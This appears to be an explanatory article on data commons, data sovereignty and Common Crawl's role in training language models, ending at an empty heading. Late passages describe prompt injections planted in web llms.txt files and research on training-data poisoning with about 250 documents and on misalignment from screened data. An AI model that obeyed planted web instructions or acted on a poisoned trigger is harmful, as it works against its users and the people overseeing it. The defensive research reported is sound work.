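# Data commons, data sovereignty and data sharing in AI safety and governance

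## What data commons, trusted sharing and data sovereignty are, and why they matter for AI safety

Data governance is the set of laws, contracts and customs that determine who may collect, copy, share and inspect data. It matters for artificial intelligence because an AI model learns most of what it can do from material that other people produced, such as web pages, books, photographs, computer code and medical records. A *data commons* is a data resource that many users share under rules that a community or public-interest body sets and enforces. *Trusted sharing* is a looser term for arrangements in which a holder releases data only to people it has vetted, or a trustee manages the data for the people it concerns. *Data sovereignty* is the claim of a state, people or community to decide how others use data about it or from it. Decisions about data matter for AI safety, the work of keeping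 AI systems from causing serious harm, because they affect both how a model behaves and how much outsiders can find out about it.

### How a model learns from data

A language model begins as a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are close to random. Its developers gather text from the internet and other sources, remove duplicates and much of the low-quality material, and feed the rest to the model piece by piece. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the text that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction more accurate. This stage, called *pretraining*, uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an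 expert survey of the field.

The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not yet answer questions dependably. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as good answers to typical requests, or radiological images if hospitals will use it. They also apply reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people rated well or that a program could verify, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

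A model's faults, like its abilities, come from its training data. Models tend to perform worse in languages that make up little of that data. If questions from a benchmark test appear in the pretraining text, the model's score on that test overstates its ability. A model trained on thousands of documents about attacking computer networks could have learned how to do it. Fine-tuning can teach the model to refuse requests for help with such attacks, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that models form their core representations of knowledge during pretraining. Many proposals for safer data therefore start with the pretraining data.

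### Four routes from data to safety

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, under what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. With it, a developer can trace a fault to its source, remove a collection whose owner has withdrawn permission, and better judge how easily a stranger could have planted text to change the model's behaviour, an attack known as data poisoning. The legal stakes are also considerable. *Rethinking AI data*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts more than 50 copyright and data protection lawsuits worldwide.

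A dataset's quality depends on its accuracy, its coverage and how free it is of abusive or duplicated material. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024), a white paper from the European think tank Open Future, reports that audits have linked poorly kept datasets to test questions leaking into training data, unintended biases, and models weaker than their makers expected. Making a dataset larger does not fix these problems. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) cites research in which harmful content grew along with the dataset.

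Training data also affects whether a model develops dangerous capabilities. If pretraining leaves out text on building weapons or breaking into computers, the model may never learn those skills, which would be a more robust protection than teaching it to refuse. It is still unclear how well this works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering must become more thorough as models grow, since larger models learn more from each example, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from documents that a filter judged harmless.

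Outside testers can also check a model for dangerous abilities more effectively if they know what data it was trained on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets a minimum for what developers should tell them: the topics and sources excluded, the dual-use topics kept (those with both peaceful and harmful applications), and the subjects that fine-tuning and safety training covered. Fuller disclosure would add the filtering criteria, the methods for generating synthetic data, and controlled querying, which lets testers search the dataset without receiving a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent, but acknowledges that companies sometimes have trade secrets to protect.

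The same rule can help on one of these routes and do harm on another. Suppose a developer removes every document about breaking into computers from a model's training data. If the filter works, the model becomes less useful to criminals. But network defenders learn from many of the same documents, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of abilities so intertwined that filtering may not separate them. A hospital that asks the filtered model to find security holes in its network may get worse help.

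### Who decides, who may enter, who enforces

The main ways of sharing data differ in who writes the rules, whom the rules let in, and who acts when somebody breaks them.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who may use the data | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | The publisher, once, at release | Anyone, for almost any purpose | Hardly anyone; at most a rights holder who sues over a licence |
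| Data commons | A community or public-interest body, which can revise the rules | Everyone or members only, as the rules provide | The community or its stewards |
| Data trust | A trustee with a duty of loyalty to the people concerned | Users whom the trustee admits | The trustee against users, the courts against the trustee |
| Data cooperative | The members, democratically | Members, and outsiders on the members' terms | The cooperative's own officers |
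| Controlled access | The holder, often through a committee | Approved users, for approved purposes | The holder, by contract and by cutting off access |

Data trusts and cooperatives have weaknesses that are easy to miss in a table. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people in a data trust have real influence only if they can instruct the trustee; otherwise, they can only leave. A data cooperative is modelled on a credit union. It pools members' data and returns the proceeds to them, but a large one struggles to audit its own members and usually lacks the computing power to do much with the data. Controlled access can be stricter than the table suggests. In a trusted research environment, approved users analyse the data on a secure platform and take away only checked results. Health databases such as UK Biobank use this approach.

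A commons also doesn't have to be open. Tarkowski and Warso classify shared datasets as open or gated and as personal or non-personal, and give an example of each combination. Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' voice recordings, is open and personal, while Wikipedia is open and mostly non-personal. UK Biobank is gated and personal. HathiTrust, which lets researchers run computations over library collections without giving them the books, is gated and non-personal. They consider commons-based governance suitable for all four.

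Holders cannot choose freely among these arrangements, because the law treats different kinds of data differently. The OECD set out five regimes under EU law in a project called VIADUCT, which drew on 25 interviews and two workshops in 2025:

- *Copyrighted content* covers creative works, including software and certain databases. Authors hold exclusive rights and can opt out of commercial AI processing.
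- *Personal data* is any information about an identifiable person. Anyone who trains on it needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest.
- *Trade secrets* are datasets whose value lies in their secrecy. Their owners can share them under strict safeguards.
- *Public sector data* comprises statutes, statistics, registries and the like, which public bodies must publish for reuse at no more than cost.
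- *Open data* is data that anyone can access, use and share for any purpose, free of charge.

A single scraped web page may fall under several of these regimes. A news article, for example, is a copyrighted work and may also contain personal data. The project proposes legal compliance, trust and fairness as guiding principles for every regime. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) describes current opt-out signals, licensing deals and privacy-preserving computation as only partial remedies, limited by problems with scale or common standards.

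### Ostrom's principles, and where data differs from a pasture

The theory behind the word "commons" comes from the study of pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such a resource will ruin it. If *n* herders share a pasture, an extra animal brings its owner a benefit *b* and does damage *c* to the grass. All the herders share the damage, so the owner bears only *c/n*. The owner therefore gains from adding the animal whenever *b* exceeds *c/n*, even if *c* is far greater than *b*. Each herder reasons the same way and the grass disappears. The usual conclusion was that private owners or the state must take over the resource.

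The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules at all, which is rarer than he supposed. Many communities had written rules for themselves and kept them up for centuries. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, also cited experiments in which merely letting participants talk to each other reduced overharvesting, and large studies of Nepalese irrigation systems and of forests around the world that cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage better than users. From her field cases she drew eight design principles that long-lived institutions tend to share. For a shared dataset they would require roughly the following:

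1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows what belongs to the dataset and who may draw on it.
2. Rules that fit local conditions and tie use to contribution, so that heavy users help to pay for hosting and cleaning.
3. Collective choice: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring by people who answer to the users, which for data means audits of provenance and of use.
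5. Graduated sanctions, for instance a warning, then a suspension, then exclusion.
6. Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes, such as a contributor's demand to have recordings removed.
7. Recognition by outside authorities of the community's right to organise, through a legal form such as a trust or cooperative.
8. Nested layers, so that a local archive can run its own affairs inside a larger federation.

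Garrido-Merchán uses these principles to classify AI projects. One axis of his taxonomy is the resource that people hold in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation (benchmarks, documentation standards, software tools), or energy. The other axis is the eight principles, which gives forty cells, and a real institution covers some of them. The United States' National AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing and data, does well on monitoring but less well on collective choice, because administrators, not users, decide who gets an allocation. He also argues that a commons in only one resource is fragile. For example, a freely downloadable model trained on undisclosed data doesn't change who holds power. The taxonomy makes very different projects comparable, but it doesn't measure whether projects that satisfy more principles produce safer models.

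Purtova (2021), in *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*, points out that calling data a common-pool resource in the economist's sense implies that keeping people out is difficult and that one person's use leaves less for others. The analogy with pastures fails on the second condition, because copying a dataset leaves the original intact. Garrido-Merchán, following later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, answers that the labour and infrastructure around data are scarce. Somebody has to clean the files, document them, renew consents, defend the licence and pay for the servers.

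People who use a data commons can exhaust others' willingness to contribute to it, which also damages the integrity of the collection. Volunteers who find a company profiting from their recordings in ways they dislike may stop recording. Tarkowski and Warso warn that such losses of trust would be devastating to shared resources over time, and Tarkowski describes a "data winter" in which holders withdraw datasets for fear of exploitation. Some of this is already visible. The OECD reports that website owners are putting up technical and contractual barriers to scraping, while low-quality AI-generated text fills more of the web.

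The gap also changes which of Ostrom's principles work. A village can limit the number of cattle and confiscate a trespasser's animals. A data steward who discovers misuse can cut off future access but cannot recall copies that people already have, so graduated sanctions are much less effective once a dataset can be downloaded. Stewards therefore have to rely more on boundaries and monitoring, and put both in place before release.

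Tarkowski and Warso set out Open Future's six principles for AI datasets, which match these conditions more directly. Stewards should share as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions; document the data and its sources; respect the choices of the people who appear in it or created it; protect the commons, including by making sure some of the value returns to it; maintain quality; and put trusted institutions that involve the community in charge. None of the six principles is specifically about penalties for rule-breakers, which Ostrom found in the institutions that lasted.

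### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Arguments about national control of data often confuse three concepts. *Data residency* is where data is physically stored. *Data localisation* is a legal requirement to store or process data within a territory. *Data sovereignty* concerns who makes decisions about data, wherever it is stored. Even official documents confuse these terms. *Data Sovereignty and Data Localization* (2023), from Sri Lanka's government technology agency, ICTA, uses "data residency" as another name for localisation.

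Data localisation rules vary in strictness, as examples from the OECD show. Sweden requires companies to keep accounting records in the country for seven years but lets them hold copies elsewhere. Australia requires health records to be kept in the country but lets patients and registered providers access them from abroad. Indonesia's 2019 regulation is much stricter, calling for all data to be managed, processed and stored domestically except where the technology is unavailable. By early 2023 there were 100 localisation measures in 40 countries, according to the OECD's *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, and more than two-thirds combined local storage with a ban on transfers. Japan's economy ministry, METI, lists governments' reasons for localisation, including privacy, access for regulators, national security and the growth of a domestic digital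 industry.

Storing data within a country does not guarantee that country control over it. In November 2026 Canada's government defined a "sovereign" provider of AI computing as one that is incorporated and ultimately owned in Canada, runs its infrastructure there, and stores and processes data there. The government will cover up to 80 per cent of eligible costs for companies that use such a provider, and up to 50 per cent for those that use a foreign firm's Canadian subsidiary. Geist (2026), in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, argues that this still falls short. A US statute, the CLOUD Act, lets US courts demand records from any company that has sufficient links to the United States and has the records in its possession, custody or control. This applies regardless of who owns the company, so a Canadian company with American operations may have to comply. Where data is stored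 also affects its exposure to physical attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates and narrowly missed a third. *Who controls data controls the future* (The Korea Times, 2026) calls this the first attack on a commercial data centre as a military target.

Like states, Indigenous peoples in several countries claim authority over data. They claim it collectively, over data about themselves, and may assert it against their own government as readily as against a foreign company. A data localisation law doesn't give them this authority if the ministry that stores the data also decides who uses it. Garrido-Merchán observes that making the data fully open can violate their authority too.

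### The dispute over openness and control

Advocates of open data argue that it allows scrutiny and is fairer. If anyone can download a dataset, anyone can audit it, and a university or small company can build on it without buying a licence from a large competitor. Tarkowski, writing in partnership with the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adds that sharing datasets saves developers from collecting the same material twice. He also reports critics' objection that mass scraping extracts the world's knowledge for a few firms, and that this amounts to digital colonialism for poorer countries.

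Open Future's position grows out of that complaint. Its founders use the phrase "paradox of open" to mean that resources everyone may use can challenge concentrated power but can also increase it, because the companies with the most computing power and customers gain most from free material. Open Future's *Data commons primer* (2022) therefore presents the commons as an alternative both to stronger property rights in data and to relying on privacy rights alone.

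Some scholars who take data commons seriously doubt how much the idea can achieve. Van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia (2024) argue in *Data commons* that the term combines two contested concepts and tends to recast social and political problems as technological ones. In *Thinking of data as an economic good*, Purtova and van Maanen (2022) object similarly to much of data policy, arguing that governance that starts from data's economic value will only produce more data, whatever its other stated goals. If they are right, a commons whose main purpose is to supply AI developers will not protect people just because it is a commons.

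Supporters of national control worry more about dependence. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by two policy institutes, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, identifies four motives behind such policies: security, economic gain, models that reflect local language and law, and a stronger voice in international rule-making. Export controls and tariff threats have given countries concrete reasons to fear losing access to foreign technology. The desire for local models has produced working systems such as Singapore's SEA-LION, built for Southeast Asian languages partly to avoid what its developers saw as a "West Coast American bias".

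The same report concludes that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and chips to data and models. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries map what they depend on, diversify their suppliers, and keep their systems compatible with others. Several American technology companies that stand to lose from national restrictions donate to both institutes, though Brookings states that no donation influenced the findings. The report's test for protectionism is still useful. It counts a policy as industrial strategy if it builds domestic capacity while leaving the market open to competition, but not if it shuts out foreign providers to favour national champions.

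The US government has argued against localisation more bluntly. In a diplomatic cable of 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to oppose such laws because they raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI services and enable censorship, according to *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CP24. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud computing expert and former intelligence overseer, replied that the administration was asking Europeans to disregard their own privacy rules to benefit American business. Rubio's objections and Hubert's criticism may both be right. The OECD also found that localisation can increase exposure to fraud and cyberattack, though it drew on accounts from payment, cloud and airline businesses, which bear the costs of compliance.

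The charge of censorship has more specific evidence. Researchers from Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, accept in Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* that states have a genuine interest in controlling sensitive government data and in AI that serves local needs. They worry about what "local" comes to mean where criticising the authorities is a crime. China and Vietnam already require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive subjects. In an experiment in November 2025, the media research lab Gazzetta found that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, but suppressed it more aggressively than either.

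## Common Crawl: the open web archive behind many language models

Common Crawl is an American nonprofit that copies billions of web pages every month and lets anyone download the archive without payment or approval. The archive dates back to 2008 and holds more than nine petabytes (nine million gigabytes), according to *Common Crawl Foundation*, a profile published by the IIPC, the international association of web archives. More than 10,000 research papers cite it, many of them on subjects other than chatbots, such as linguistics and internet security.

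Its greatest influence, though, has been on language models. Of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023, 64 per cent used at least one filtered version of the archive, according to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study cited in metehanai's newsletter post *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*. The study also reports that over 80 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, came from Common Crawl. The New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, gives the figure as 60 per cent. Both figures are right. The larger is the archive's share of the text that OpenAI collected, and the smaller is its share of the training text, in which OpenAI repeated smaller sources that it thought better, such as Wikipedia.

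### From web page to training text

The process starts with a crawler called CCBot, which fetches a page and adds the links on it to a list of addresses to visit. That list has grown to over a trillion addresses, so CCBot can visit only a sample. It favours domains with high *harmonic centrality*. For a domain *x*, this is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over every other domain *y*, where *d* is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A newspaper that thousands of sites link to directly scores high, so CCBot visits it often, while a new blog that nobody links to scores close to zero.

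Before fetching anything from a site, CCBot reads its robots.txt file, where the owner lists the crawlers that should stay away. Two lines in this file are enough to tell CCBot to stay off the whole site. Compliance is voluntary. Common Crawl's *CCBot* page warns that other crawlers falsely identify themselves as CCBot, so Common Crawl publishes CCBot's range of network addresses to help site owners recognize the real one.

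CCBot stores each page in a WARC file, a standard format among libraries and archivists. A WARC record contains the server's complete response, including the page's code, along with the time of capture. From these files, Common Crawl derives two smaller sets, WAT files for metadata such as links and WET files for plain text. *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025) lists about 98 tebibytes of compressed WARC files and only about 7 tebibytes of text. The plain text still contains menus, cookie notices and advertisements, so many developers extract the main text from the WARC files themselves.

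Next, developers remove duplicates, since the same press release or software licence may appear on thousands of sites. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words and compares the two sets of runs, *A* and *B*, by their Jaccard similarity, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so developers apply a hash function, which turns each run into a number that looks random, and keep only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Hugging Face, the company that built the FineWeb training set, used 112 such functions in 14 groups of 8 and treated two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched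 in at least one group. For pages with similarity *s*, the probability of such a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77 per cent when *s* is 0.75 and about 5 per cent when *s* is 0.5.

The last step is quality filtering, where developers make most of the judgements about what to include in a model's training data. Some keep pages that resemble a reference collection of good writing, and some have defined "good" as whatever users of the forum Reddit voted up. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* objects that this lets a mostly white and male audience make the choice. Another filter deletes any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities, which can remove pages about sexual health as easily as pornography. Common Crawl deletes very little. It has added quality and subject labels from IBM's GneissWeb project, as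 Common Crawl's *October/November 2025 Newsletter* (2025) explains, but the labelled pages stay in the archive, and each developer decides what to do with them.

Common Crawl leaves the filtering to others, which suits researchers who study misinformation or hate speech and need to see it, but also means that nobody in particular is responsible for the text that reaches a model. More than 50 filtered versions of the archive circulate, including Google's C4, each with its own rules. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* recommends that AI developers set up or support dedicated intermediaries to filter the archive openly and keep the filters up to date.

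### Who runs the archive and who pays for it

Gil Elbaz, a technology entrepreneur, founded Common Crawl and funded almost all of it through his family's foundation for over fifteen years. Intellispect's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, drawn from a US tax filing, lists three unpaid officers and directors: Elbaz as president, Carl Malamud as secretary and treasurer, and Nova Spivack as a director. The executive director, Rich Skrenta, has a background in search engines.

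In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave Common Crawl $250,000 each. Skrenta says that donations from AI companies and others cover a small fraction of its operating needs, and that no donor controls what it collects or removes. The tax filings make the "small fraction" claim hard to accept. Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* records $500,000 from the Elbaz foundation in 2023, the same as the two AI companies' combined gifts. It also reports revenue of $1.5 million for 2024, up 13 per cent on the year before, which implies that the two companies supplied more than a third of about $1.3 million in 2023. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association of American publishers, calculates that over 60 per cent of donations in 2024 came from donors with close links to leading AI companies or data brokers, though it includes a foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt in that group. Skrenta may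 be thinking of the full cost of the service, which he puts at millions of dollars. Amazon hosts the archive under a sponsorship programme for open data, and counting the value of that hosting would make the cash gifts a smaller share of the total.

Common Crawl therefore depends on money from companies that would lose from the stricter terms of use that publishers want, but this does not prove that donors influence what the archive contains.

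### The dispute over consent

On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who had compared Common Crawl's public statements with the files in its archive. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, summarises his findings. The archive held millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge for access. The New York Times had asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers and other rights holders, had made a removal request in July 2024. Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance in December 2024 that the work was about half complete, and other publishers heard figures of 50, 70 and then 80 per cent. But the storage system records when each file last changed, and Reisner found no content file that had changed after 2016.

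He also found that Common Crawl's public search tool gave wrong results. A search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained Times articles. The same happened with more than 1,000 other domains, many of which belonged to publishers that had sent legal requests. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

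Skrenta replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denies lying to publishers and says that CCBot never logs in to a site or goes behind a paywall. He acknowledges, however, that Common Crawl cannot edit published WARC files to delete pages, because the files are immutable and editing them would break their integrity. Instead, he says, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. He also says that Common Crawl never designed its search tool to confirm whether a page had been removed.

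Reisner and Skrenta can both be right about paywalls. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor, then run code in the browser that hides it from non-subscribers. CCBot doesn't run that code, so it gets the article without evading anything. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, a blog post sympathetic to Reisner, points out that publishers set up their sites this way partly so that search engines could read the full text, and that they could have built stricter paywalls. Skrenta's reply about deletion supports Reisner's main finding. If "removal" means hiding a page from the index, anyone who downloads the files in bulk still gets the page, including developers of language models. The page is hidden only from people who look pages up one at a time, which would include most publishers and many outside auditors.

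In a letter of 29 April, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), the publishers' trade association News/Media Alliance asked Common Crawl to remove articles swiftly when a publisher requests it, prohibit use of the archive for AI, and cut off users who disobey. Some of the Alliance's members had been waiting more than two and a half years for an answer to their requests. The Alliance also objected to Common Crawl's terms of use, which require users to indemnify Common Crawl against claims over AI training. It argued that these terms show Common Crawl expects and invites the use of its archive for AI training. According to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), 20 publishers joined the opt-out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today.

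In June a second association, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it already had. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) also reports an accusation that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying and then, after long delays, said the cost of the technical work prevented it from doing so. The association's lawyers are considering whether such statements amount to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation, a claim that would not depend on how courts decide the copyright question. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

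The copyright question is still open. Common Crawl and AI companies rely on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, while Digital Content Next argues that copyright owners shouldn't have to opt out at all. Two California rulings in 2025 found training to be fair use on the facts of those cases, but one of the judges refused to extend that to a library of pirated books. On 10 July 2026, Hachette, Elsevier, Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over the use of books to train its Gemini models. Search Engine Journal's *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* reports that they allege Google got some copies through Common Crawl, which had collected them from pirate sites. If so, the publishers could not have prevented it with robots.txt, because the file applies only to the site that hosts it.

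Common Crawl has meanwhile carried on much as before, releasing an archive every month through October 2026. Skrenta's main response to publishers has been to work on better signals. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) points to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that is drafting a common way for sites to state their preferences about AI.

### Why deletion is hard, and what the registry does

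The October 2025 crawl packed 2.61 billion pages into 100,000 WARC files, so each file holds about 26,000 pages, one after another. An index records which file a page is in, the byte where it starts and its length. If Common Crawl cut out one page, every later page in that file would move, so their index entries and any pointers researchers had saved would lead to the wrong place. The file's checksum, a short code users check to confirm that a copy is intact, would also change.

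These problems make deletion difficult, but not impossible. Common Crawl could write a new version of each affected file and publish a new index. It could also overwrite a page with filler of the same length, so that the other pages stay where they were. Either would be a large job, because a newspaper's articles are scattered through many files in more than a hundred crawls, and a small nonprofit might reasonably say it can't afford it. The News/Media Alliance notes that the terms of use do give Common Crawl the right to remove any page at any time for any reason.

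In one reported case, Common Crawl seems to have deleted content at scale. Creative Industries News' *Common Crawl removes over two million news articles from its database* says that it did so at the request of BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* traces the news to a BREIN press release of 4 November 2025, the same day The Atlantic reported that no content file had changed in nine years. Both accounts could be true if Common Crawl removed the Dutch articles from its index but left the files alone, or if it changed the files after Reisner looked. BREIN's announcement alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

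The format that frustrates publishers is useful in safety work. If a model behaves strangely whenever a certain name appears, and its developer recorded which crawl they used, an investigator can search identical files for the pages responsible. This would be impossible if the archive's keepers had quietly edited it. Publicly logging what was deleted, when and at whose request would preserve much of this benefit while still respecting the publisher.

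Common Crawl instead offers an opt-out registry, a public list of the legal requests it has received. It introduced the registry in September 2025 because, it said, many users of the archive didn't know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). The News/Media Alliance's entry alone now lists more than 900 news websites. Developers can match the listed domains against the addresses in the archive and drop every page that matches. But the registry doesn't remove anything from the archive, and the Alliance complains that it includes no instruction to avoid the listed content. Common Crawl's rules don't require developers to use the registry.

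Mozilla's Stefan Baack had suggested a stronger measure in 2024, which was to require anyone who uses the archive to say so. Many open datasets have such a rule, and it would have helped publishers find out which models were trained on their work. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the proposal and didn't plan to adopt it, because policing users was not Common Crawl's job.

### Do opt-outs shrink and skew the archive?

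The best-known evidence that they do is *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers. They examined about 14,000 web domains in three large training sets made from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). Some of these domains contributed the most text, and the rest were a random sample. For each domain, the researchers traced how robots.txt and the terms of service had changed over time. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt restrictions put off limits at least 5 per cent of all the tokens in C4, and at least 28 per cent of those from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

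The gap between 5 and 28 per cent is the main reason to expect skew. Sites with professional editors and lawyers opted out much faster than the rest of the web. If developers respected those opt-outs, models would learn from data with a smaller share of journalism.

Later counts suggest that blocking has spread. Data from the marketing company BuzzStream in January 2026, cited by Search Engine Journal, showed that 79 per cent of top news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler. PPC Land reports that CCBot had overtaken OpenAI's crawler as the one most often blocked by the 1,000 most popular websites. Neither count weights sites by how much text they contribute, so they can't be compared directly with the audit's percentages. The counts may also miss sites that use "robot defences", which turn crawlers away automatically and leave no trace in robots.txt. Participants at a workshop that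 Common Crawl attended discussed the increasing use of these defences. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare sells a service of this kind that lets sites block CCBot or charge for each page it crawls.

The archive's own figures show a fall that looks like the shrinkage the audit predicted, but its cause is unclear. The number of pages collected fell by 17 per cent, from 2.61 billion in October 2025 to 2.16 billion in October 2026. The August crawls fell by 12 per cent over the same period. The number of hosts, or separate web addresses such as news.example.com, fell from 47 million in October 2025 to 40.2 million in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The number of pages that CCBot had never visited before hardly changed, at roughly 0.7 billion in both crawls, so most of the fall was in repeat visits. Sites that had begun to block CCBot would produce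 this pattern, but so would an ordinary change in scheduling, since the crawler goes back less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). Common Crawl hasn't said which caused the fall.

Opting out affects only future crawls. A newspaper that blocked CCBot in 2023 still has older articles in the archive, and a model trained on them will learn much more from the paper's coverage of 2015 than from its coverage of 2025. The archive keeps growing, but without new material from the sites that leave. Recent, well-edited material matters a good deal for a model that answers questions about medicine or elections.

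Which sites stay in Common Crawl also matters. Common Crawl has published articles encouraging companies to let CCBot in, arguing that a business absent from AI training data will become invisible to people who ask chatbots for recommendations. Marketers have good reason to take that advice, so if newspapers leave and advertisers join, the commons could drift towards promotional text even if its size stayed the same. More helpfully, Common Crawl is also trying to improve coverage of languages that its crawler tends to miss, and by November 2025 volunteers had suggested more than 5,500 addresses in 193 languages. That is a small number compared with two billion pages a month, though each address may lead to a whole site.

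Part of the trouble is that a publisher can't use robots.txt to share its pages with historians but not AI companies through Common Crawl, because one crawler, CCBot, serves both. If the publisher blocks CCBot, researchers with no interest in AI lose the pages as well. Google has a separate label, Google-Extended, with which a site can refuse Gemini training and stay in Google's search results. Common Crawl has no equivalent, and since it can't control what people do with a download, such a label would work only if they chose to honour it. The European Union gives machine-readable opt-outs legal force in some circumstances.

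Companies that can afford it may buy the missing articles directly from publishers. Universities and small developers mostly can't, and they need an open archive most. Licensed collections such as the Common Pile offer them another source of text, but are much smaller than Common Crawl.

### Anyone can publish into the archive

CCBot does not check who wrote a page or why. Anyone with a website, a blog or an account on a public forum can publish text that the crawler may collect, and the filters applied afterwards are based on style, language and vocabulary, and rarely on the author. Harmonic centrality gives some protection because the crawler makes few visits to obscure new domains, but a page on a large and popular platform benefits from the platform's ranking.

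Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files named llms.txt from its July 2026 crawl. Site owners write these files to guide language models around their sites, but a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make an AI system do something its user didn't ask for. These instructions target models that read the web while they work, and they won't necessarily do harm in training data. But they show that people who want to manipulate AI systems publish on the open web, and that the crawler collects what they write.

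In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that poisoning a model, or changing it by planting text in its training data, depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size, and added different numbers of poisoned documents. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Until recently, most researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control some fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models steadily harder to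 poison because they train on more text.

For scale, 250 pages would be about one in every nine million in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl. An attack would be harder than that comparison suggests, because the researchers put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a stranger's pages would first have to be crawled and then survive deduplication and filtering. The behaviour they tested was also narrow and fairly harmless, with the model producing gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in its input. The result doesn't show that the same number of documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code or drop its safeguards, or that the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Even so, it is evidence against the argument that a corpus this large is safe because it dilutes whatever a stranger adds.

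Screening, the obvious defence, has limits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen on its content and still leave a model misaligned. If reading a document isn't enough to tell whether it is safe, developers need to know where it came from.

Common Crawl gives developers some provenance information, because every record includes the page's address and the time it was captured. In *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, davanstrien shows how anyone with a laptop can query the index of a whole crawl without downloading the pages. A developer could use the index to give less weight to domains that appeared last month, or to find every model affected once someone identifies a bad site. But developers can't tell from an address who wrote the page, whether it is a pirated copy, or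 whether the domain has changed hands since the last crawl. Many also discard the addresses when they build a training set.

### How far Common Crawl is a commons

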